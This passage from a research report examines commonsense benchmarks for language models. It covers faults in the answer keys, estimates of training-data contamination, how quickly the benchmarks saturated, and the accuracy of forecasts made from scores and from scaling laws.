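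The effect of implausible wrong answers is hard to isolate. Qwen scored 86% on the questions that had them and 84% on all questions, which implies roughly 73% on the rest. But about 70% of the rest are video captions, which are harder for the models anyway.

Language errors in the right answer lower a model's score when researchers compare the probabilities of the answers, because a misspelt ending is less probable. Using Gemini, the researchers found language errors in 24.1% of right answers, and Qwen scored 79% on those questions when they compared probabilities. When the prompt listed all the options together, the errors did not affect Qwen's score.

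Gemini also judged that 8.0% of questions had several correct options and that in 1.1% the official answer was not the best one. These faults keep even a perfect reasoner below 100%. If each of the 8.0% had two equally good answers, and no question had both faults, such a reasoner could expect to lose

1.1 + 8.0 / 2 = 5.1 points

That would put the ceiling near 95%, close to both the human baseline of 95.6% and GPT-4's score of 95.3%. A model could exceed that ceiling only by luck or by learning patterns in the answer key.

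The estimate is unreliable because people disagreed about what counts as a fault. Two annotators checked 100 questions. On implausible wrong answers, they agreed with each other only 40% of the time, less than expected by chance given how often each flagged a fault. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%, so the 85.1% figure depends heavily on who is judging. The 8.0% figure is even less reliable, because agreement on which other options were equally correct was close to zero. The grammar findings are more reliable, since the two annotators agreed on 73% to 86% of questions.

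The 1.1% is probably too low. The researchers had told Gemini the official answer, which may have made it less likely to choose another. The two people chose the same best ending on only 86 of the 100 questions, so doubtful cases may be more common than Gemini's results indicate.

Some WinoGrande questions are also flawed. Kocijan and colleagues cite one about covering round tables with square tablecloths that asks which of the two was square, so the sentence contains its own answer. They found other questions hard to understand. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, discarded 82 of the 1,267 validation questions for bad grammar, clues from word association and similar defects.

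### Contamination

A question that is sound in itself can still measure memory if the model met it in training. Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. They flag the questions that match and compare the model's score on all questions with its score on the clean ones. If a share *d* of the questions is flagged, then

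score on all − score on clean = *d* × (score on flagged − score on clean)

The left-hand side is the estimated gain from contamination. The GPT-3 report, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), flagged a question from these tests if it shared a run of 8 to 13 words, depending on the test, with any training document. It gave no figures for SIQA.

| Test | Questions flagged | Score on flagged | Score on clean | Score on all |
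|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 164 of 273 | 90.2% | 86.2% | 88.6% |
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 89.9% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag | 152 of 10,042 | 86.2% | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| ARC Easy | 89 of 2,268 | 77.5% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 31 of 1,144 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| WinoGrande | 0 of 1,267 | – | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The estimated gain is 3.0 points on PIQA, 2.4 on the Winograd schemas and 0.1 on HellaSwag. A manual check confirmed that 132 of the Winograd schemas were in the training data, though in a different format. The cause of the PIQA gain is less clear. The training data included some of the web pages that PIQA's question writers had used, but a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop on the clean questions. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the questions copied from web pages were easier.

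PIQA shows why overlap alone does not prove that a score is inflated. The estimated gain measures the effect of contamination only if flagged and clean questions are equally hard. The matching text may also not contain the answer. In three reading tests, more than 90% of questions matched the training data, but in every case that Brown and colleagues inspected, the data contained only the source passage and not the questions. The search can also underestimate contamination, because it misses paraphrases and translations.

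Estimates for HellaSwag depend greatly on the method. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) counted a token as contaminated if it was part of a run of more than ten tokens that also appeared in the training data, and called a question "dirty" if over 80% of its tokens were contaminated. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), 848 HellaSwag questions (8.4%) were dirty by this definition, and the largest Llama 2 model scored 7.4 points higher on them than on the others. By the formula above, that difference would add only about 0.6 points to the total score.

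A year later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers flagged 85% of HellaSwag and estimated a gain of 14.3 to 14.8 points. They flagged a question if enough of its tokens fell in eight-token runs that matched the training data. For each benchmark, they chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain, which tends to overstate the effect. Larger models generally memorize more, yet the estimate was nearly the same for all three model sizes, so differences in difficulty between flagged and unflagged questions may explain much of it. The estimated gain for PIQA was also high.

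Training data is likely to overlap with HellaSwag even if the benchmark itself never leaks, because many of its right endings come from WikiHow. A model trained on the source article has already seen the right ending follow the passage. This may not raise scores much. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training data, removed the contaminated HellaSwag examples from its training set, and performance did not fall. This is better evidence than an overlap count because it changes the training data and keeps the questions the same, though it applies only to the project's own data and models.

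However, deliberately leaking answers into training data can raise scores. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new database and Python tasks, each with four options and a correct answer that reasoning could not reveal. He trained one version of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another version on the answers to the other half, repeating each answer 32 times. Across two models and both kinds of task, accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher when a version had been trained on a task's answer than when it had not, up from about 25%. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the effect.

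The size of this effect does not carry over to commonsense tests, where a model can also reason its way to the answer. Singh also tested the models right after the exposure, so his figures do not measure how much of the effect would remain after further training on other text.

Models score higher on WinoGrande's original questions than on paraphrased ones, but the evidence suggests that memorization is not the reason. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased the validation questions so that the blank came at the end, and all ten models in their main comparison scored lower. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. The researchers then searched two public training sets for the original questions and found 22 of them, or 1.7%, in the data for the first LLaMA models. Those models did not score significantly better on the 22 questions, though a comparison with so few could easily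 miss a small effect. The stronger evidence is that the largest model in the open Pythia family, whose training data contained none of the questions, still fell from 63% to 52%.

Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores on the paraphrased questions could come from a change in scoring method rather than the new wording. For the original questions, they compared how probable each noun made the words after the blank, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did. The paraphrases put the blank at the end, so they compared the probabilities of the two nouns themselves, and a common noun may be more probable than a rare one in any sentence. Separating the two causes would require paraphrases that keep the blank in the middle.

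### The dispute over the Winograd schemas

In a 2023 paper, Kocijan and colleagues judged that models had largely overcome the Winograd Schema Challenge but that commonsense reasoning remained unsolved. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to design the challenge. They now thought it had been a mistake to assume that because people seem to use commonsense knowledge to resolve the pronouns, a machine would need it too. They also pointed out that the schemas cover a small part of common sense. Only one involves reasoning about what people know of other people's beliefs, and hardly any require knowledge of crafts or farming. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for that answer.

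They also relied on Elazar and colleagues' claim that the success might be largely due to artifacts. This is the weakest part of their case, because GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the schemas without fine-tuning. It had not trained on WinoGrande's 40,000 sentences, so they cannot explain its score. Lenient scoring cannot explain it either, because even if every mistake fell in a different pair, GPT-3 would have got about 2 × 88.3 − 100 ≈ 77% of the pairs right, three times the chance level. It also scored 86.2% on the 109 schemas with no detected overlap with its training data.

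Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis does not cover the newer systems trained without supervision. Elazar and colleagues did test models without fine-tuning, but none like GPT-3. They called GPT-3's results "rather impressive" but warned about the schemas in its training data.

The defence is harder to make for later models, whose developers trained them further on instructions and worked examples. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports few-shot scores on WNLI, a version of the Winograd schemas that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The original GPT-3 scored 57.7%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.9%. The improvement could come from better reasoning or from practice on similar tasks during the extra training, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

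GPT-3's results on the schemas are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to resolve such pronouns from ordinary text, but weaker evidence of common sense in general. Brown and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-3 had difficulty with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, although it scored 82.8% on PIQA, which tests this kind of knowledge. That observation dates from 2020, and the failures that Kocijan and colleagues describe come from systems of 2022 or earlier, so they support the verdict on models of that time but cannot settle it for later ones.

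## How fast the benchmarks saturated, and forecasts built on their scores

A benchmark can stop being useful in two ways, and either can happen without the other. Models may reach its human baseline, after which it no longer measures how far they trail people. The best models may also score so close together that the test can no longer rank them, which is called saturation.

### Time to human level

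The table gives the time from each test's release to the first landmark score that matched its human baseline. Where no landmark score did, it gives the closest one and the remaining gap. A less prominent leaderboard entry may have matched the baseline earlier.

| Test | Released | Model and date | Distance from human baseline | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Aug 2018 | BERT, by Nov 2018 | −2 points | 3 months |
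| CommonsenseQA | Nov 2018 | KEAR, Dec 2021 | +0.5 | 37 months |
| SIQA | Apr 2019 | UNICORN, Mar 2021 | −1.2 | 23 months |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | Claude 3 Opus, Mar 2024 | −0.2 | 58 months |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | UNICORN, 2021 | −2.8 | 18–29 months |
| αNLI (baseline 91.4%) | Aug 2019 | Top leaderboard entry, 2021 | +0.5 | 17–28 months |
| αNLI (baseline 92.9%) | Aug 2019 | Top leaderboard entry, 2022 | +0.8 | 29–40 months |
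| PIQA | Nov 2019 | UNICORN, Mar 2021 | −4.8 | 16 months |

ARC has no human baseline. The Winograd schemas took the longest to saturate. RoBERTa came within two points of the lower human score about nine years after Levesque proposed them. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, 13 months after its release in May 2018, according to the 2019 AI Index.

The time models took to reach human level depends heavily on the last few points. On HellaSwag, the best score rose by 46.6 points in the first 22 months, from BERT-Large to UNICORN. The next 1.4 points, up to GPT-4, took another 24 months. The comparison is rough because UNICORN was fine-tuned and GPT-4 was not. Still, at the slower pace, a small change in the human baseline can shift the date when models reached human level by years.

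### Time until the best models score alike

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation without using human scores. For each benchmark, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the variation to be expected from a limited number of questions. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *m* is the number of questions, then

SE = √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*]

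R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. The saturation index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with this error, and close to 0 when the gap is large compared with it. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

They did not use the real number of questions for *m*, but its square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the real numbers the largest tests would nearly always appear unsaturated. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scored 96% on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions and the fifth-best scored 94%. With *m* = √10,042 ≈ 100,

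SE = √[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 100] ≈ 0.031

R = 0.02 / 0.031 ≈ 0.65

S = exp(−0.65²) ≈ 0.66

This is moderate saturation, just short of high. With all 10,042 questions, R is about 6.5 and S is nearly zero. The two models are easy to tell apart by ordinary statistics, since one answers about 200 more questions correctly. Faults in HellaSwag's answer key could explain part of such a gap, which is a reason for caution, but the square root does not estimate those faults.

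When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92. But only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation level on the five-level scale. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks.

By the main version of the index, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. The 60 include HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, SIQA and CommonsenseQA. When the researchers analyzed all the benchmarks' properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age had a modest effect, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard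 error, which lowers S even when the gap between models is the same.

Akhtar and colleagues found no clear evidence that keeping test questions private protected benchmarks from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but crowd workers wrote most of the commonsense tests.

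The index does not account for whether the best scores are near the top of the scale. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general abilities, scored 0.99 on the index although its best models got only about 79% of the questions right. On WinoGrande, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by one point, but if both answered the 1,267 validation questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points. The test therefore could not reliably separate the two models, although both were more than five points below the human baseline. On HellaSwag, the two models were 0.1 points apart, with a standard error of about 0.3.

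Developers tend to stop reporting a test once scores are high. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. The companies had adopted no new commonsense tests after 2023. The 80% threshold is crude, since on WinoGrande it is only about two thirds of the way from chance to the human baseline. But when developers stop reporting a test, forecasters get few new scores from the strongest models to check their predictions against.

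### Forecasts of particular scores

In 2019 Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the best models of the time would need over 118,000 training questions to reach human level on WinoGrande. They based this on RoBERTa's scores after training on sets of different sizes:

| Training questions | Test score | Gain from previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% | – |
| 640 | 58.6% | 8.2 points |
| 2,558 | 67.6% | 9.0 points |
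| 10,234 | 74.7% | 7.1 points |
| 40,938 | 79.1% | 4.4 points |

Each row has about four times as many questions as the one before. Even the estimate of 118,000 looks optimistic, because the gains were already shrinking. If every further fourfold increase had added 4.4 points, RoBERTa would have reached only about 82.5% with 118,000 questions and would have needed about 4.5 million to reach the human score of 94.0%.

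Larger models made the estimate irrelevant before anyone collected that many questions. UNICORN came within three points of the human score with the same WinoGrande training set, and GPT-4 came within seven with only five examples. The estimate may still have been right for RoBERTa, because Sakaguchi and colleagues had asked how much more data the existing models needed. It failed as a forecast of progress because it held the model fixed, and models changed more than any other factor.

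Public forecasts of scores on SuperGLUE, the mixed suite that includes a version of the Winograd schemas, varied in accuracy. In August 2019 the AI Index and Metaculus, a website where users forecast events, asked whether a single model would average at least 90% on it by May 2020. When the AI Index went to press, the median forecast gave this a 90% chance. Google's T5 had already scored 88.9 within five months of the suite's launch.

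Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) shows a final forecast of 85% from 74 forecasters, but the answer turned out to be no. One miss does not prove that they were overconfident, since events with an 85% chance should fail to happen about 15% of the time. Progress did slow, however, as scores neared the human baseline of 89.8. Models passed it only at the end of December 2020, about 14 months after T5 had come within a point of it.

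By 2020, forecasters had become slightly too cautious. In *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users to predict the date, and their median forecast, 11 March 2021, was ten weeks too late. Models from Microsoft and Google passed the baseline. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reports that Microsoft's team denied that its model had reached human-level understanding of language.

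A third forecast was almost exact. *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be* (MetaculusOutlooks, 2020) collected a forecast of 90.5 for the best score in mid-June 2021, and the result was 90.4. This question was easier because it stayed open until February 2021, after models had passed the human baseline, and top scores were changing slowly.

The one forecast specifically about Winograd schemas cannot be scored because Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony, 2018) collected a forecast of 88.7%. RoBERTa came close to that figure with 90.1% in November 2019, but it was not a contest entry.

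### Forecasting from compute

Researchers can also forecast a large model's score by training small ones and extrapolating. The usual method has two steps and starts from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

1. Predict the loss from compute, or from the model's size and amount of training data. Loss here measures how improbable the model finds the right answers, so lower is better. It usually falls smoothly as models grow.
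2. Predict accuracy from the loss, using an S-shaped curve that starts at chance level and flattens out at a ceiling.

If *c* is the chance level, *u* the ceiling and *L* the loss, the curve is

accuracy = *c* + (*u* − *c*) / (1 + exp[*k*(*L* − *L*₀)])

Here *L*₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between chance and the ceiling, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The forecaster has to estimate these values from models already trained.

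Scores near chance contain almost no information about the ceiling. For example, on a four-option test with *c* = 25% and *k* = 10, a curve with a ceiling of 95% and a midpoint at a loss of 0.70 is almost identical near chance to a curve with a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint at 0.77.

| Loss | Accuracy if the ceiling is 95% | Accuracy if the ceiling is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| 1.0 | 28.3% | 28.2% |
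| 0.4 | 91.7% | 59.2% |

The curves differ by about 0.1 points at a loss of 1.0, which is less than the sampling error on a test as large as HellaSwag, but by more than 30 points at a loss of 0.4. A forecaster with only the small models' scores could not tell which curve was right.

Scores near the ceiling are also a weak basis for forecasts, because they barely rise as the model improves. On the curve with the 95% ceiling, reducing the loss from 0.75 to 0.65 adds 17 points, while reducing it from 0.3 to 0.2 adds less than one. A large improvement in the model then looks like noise in the score. Forecasters rarely know the exact ceiling either, because faulty questions can put it below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that any task has such a limit if the question leaves out information needed for the answer, which larger models cannot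 recover.

### How well the two-step method works

Meta's researchers used the method to predict the ARC Challenge score of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, they trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations each and fitted a straight-line relation between compute and loss. They then fitted the S-curve to these models and the older Llama 2 models, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the most used to train any of the small models.

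The forecast was slightly too low, but the report gives no figure for the error. The Llama 2 models probably helped considerably, because they used more compute and supplied points higher up the S-curve. The report shows only this benchmark, which is not enough to judge how reliable the method is in general.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on more benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each. Together these cost about 1% as much compute as the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the first step they used the formula

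*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants fitted to the ladder models.

The table shows the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the true value. The middle column shows the error from the S-curve alone, calculated with the model's actual loss.

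| Test | Error in loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| SIQA | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

For HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA, the forecasts for both target models were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error across all eight tasks in the main analysis was about four points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training data, without first predicting the loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

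The combined error can be small even when one step is far off. On WinoGrande it was 8.9%, although the S-curve alone was off by 23.7%, so errors in the two steps must have partly cancelled out. Bhagia and colleagues left WinoGrande out of their main analysis because its results were noisy.

The ARC Challenge result also depends on which loss is used. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on the right answers with the loss on ordinary web text, the prediction error on ARC Challenge fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. They could tell which loss worked better because they already knew the target models' scores, whereas a forecaster would have to choose one before knowing them.

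Bhagia and colleagues also lacked information about the ceiling. They added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, partly because some ladder models were too weak to produce a usable curve. The added point stabilizes the fit, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible, which may not be true of some of these tests.

### Why some scores are hard to predict

As a model grows, it can assign a higher probability to the right answer and still start getting the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong answer can rise more. Suppose a small model gives the right ending a probability of 0.02 and a wrong ending 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right ending has doubled, but the larger model chooses the wrong one.

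In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that scoring the right answer against the listed wrong ones is a major source of unpredictability in benchmark results. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed compute. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy, which records only whether the right option ranked first, followed compute even less closely.

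These correlations are for single questions, and irregularities can average out over a whole test, which may be why Bhagia and colleagues could predict HellaSwag's overall score well. Taking the wrong options into account does not always improve a forecast. When Bhagia and colleagues used a loss that included the wrong options, their prediction error on HellaSwag rose from 1.4% to 7.2%.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic about how often such forecasts can work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they reexamined results for 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple extrapolation. On the others, scores stayed flat, jumped suddenly, varied too much or fell as the models improved.

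Results on the same benchmark could also vary with how a study was set up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and prompts and more answer options. On HellaSwag, two sets of training data seemed equally good when the researchers measured loss on web text, but one seemed much better when they measured it on computer code. They left SIQA out of their analysis because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

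The 39% applies to one collection of tasks and to current methods, so it is not the chance that a forecast for any particular commonsense test will succeed. Bhagia and colleagues had better results partly because their small and large models shared the same design and training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports this explanation with a review of evidence that loss tracks ability well when the training data stay the same, though forecasts of individual tasks remain mixed. The method therefore suits a developer planning its next model better than an outsider predicting the best score in the field, where training data differ between models.

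### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposed a way around the ceiling problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Its method combines results from many benchmarks to give each model a single ability value *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*C* − *D*)])

An easy test can distinguish between weak models, but a harder one is needed for strong models. Forecasters can use the scores of models tested on both to put the two tests on a single scale of ability. They can then extrapolate ability, which has no upper limit, instead of the score on one test.

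The method needs enough models with scores on both old and new tests, and fewer models have both when developers stop reporting scores on old tests. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Deveci and Ataman found that scores on tests of the same type tend to rise together, which gives the assumption some support within a type. But a model's ability value could rise because the model improved greatly at mathematics and programming, even if it improved less at everyday reasoning.
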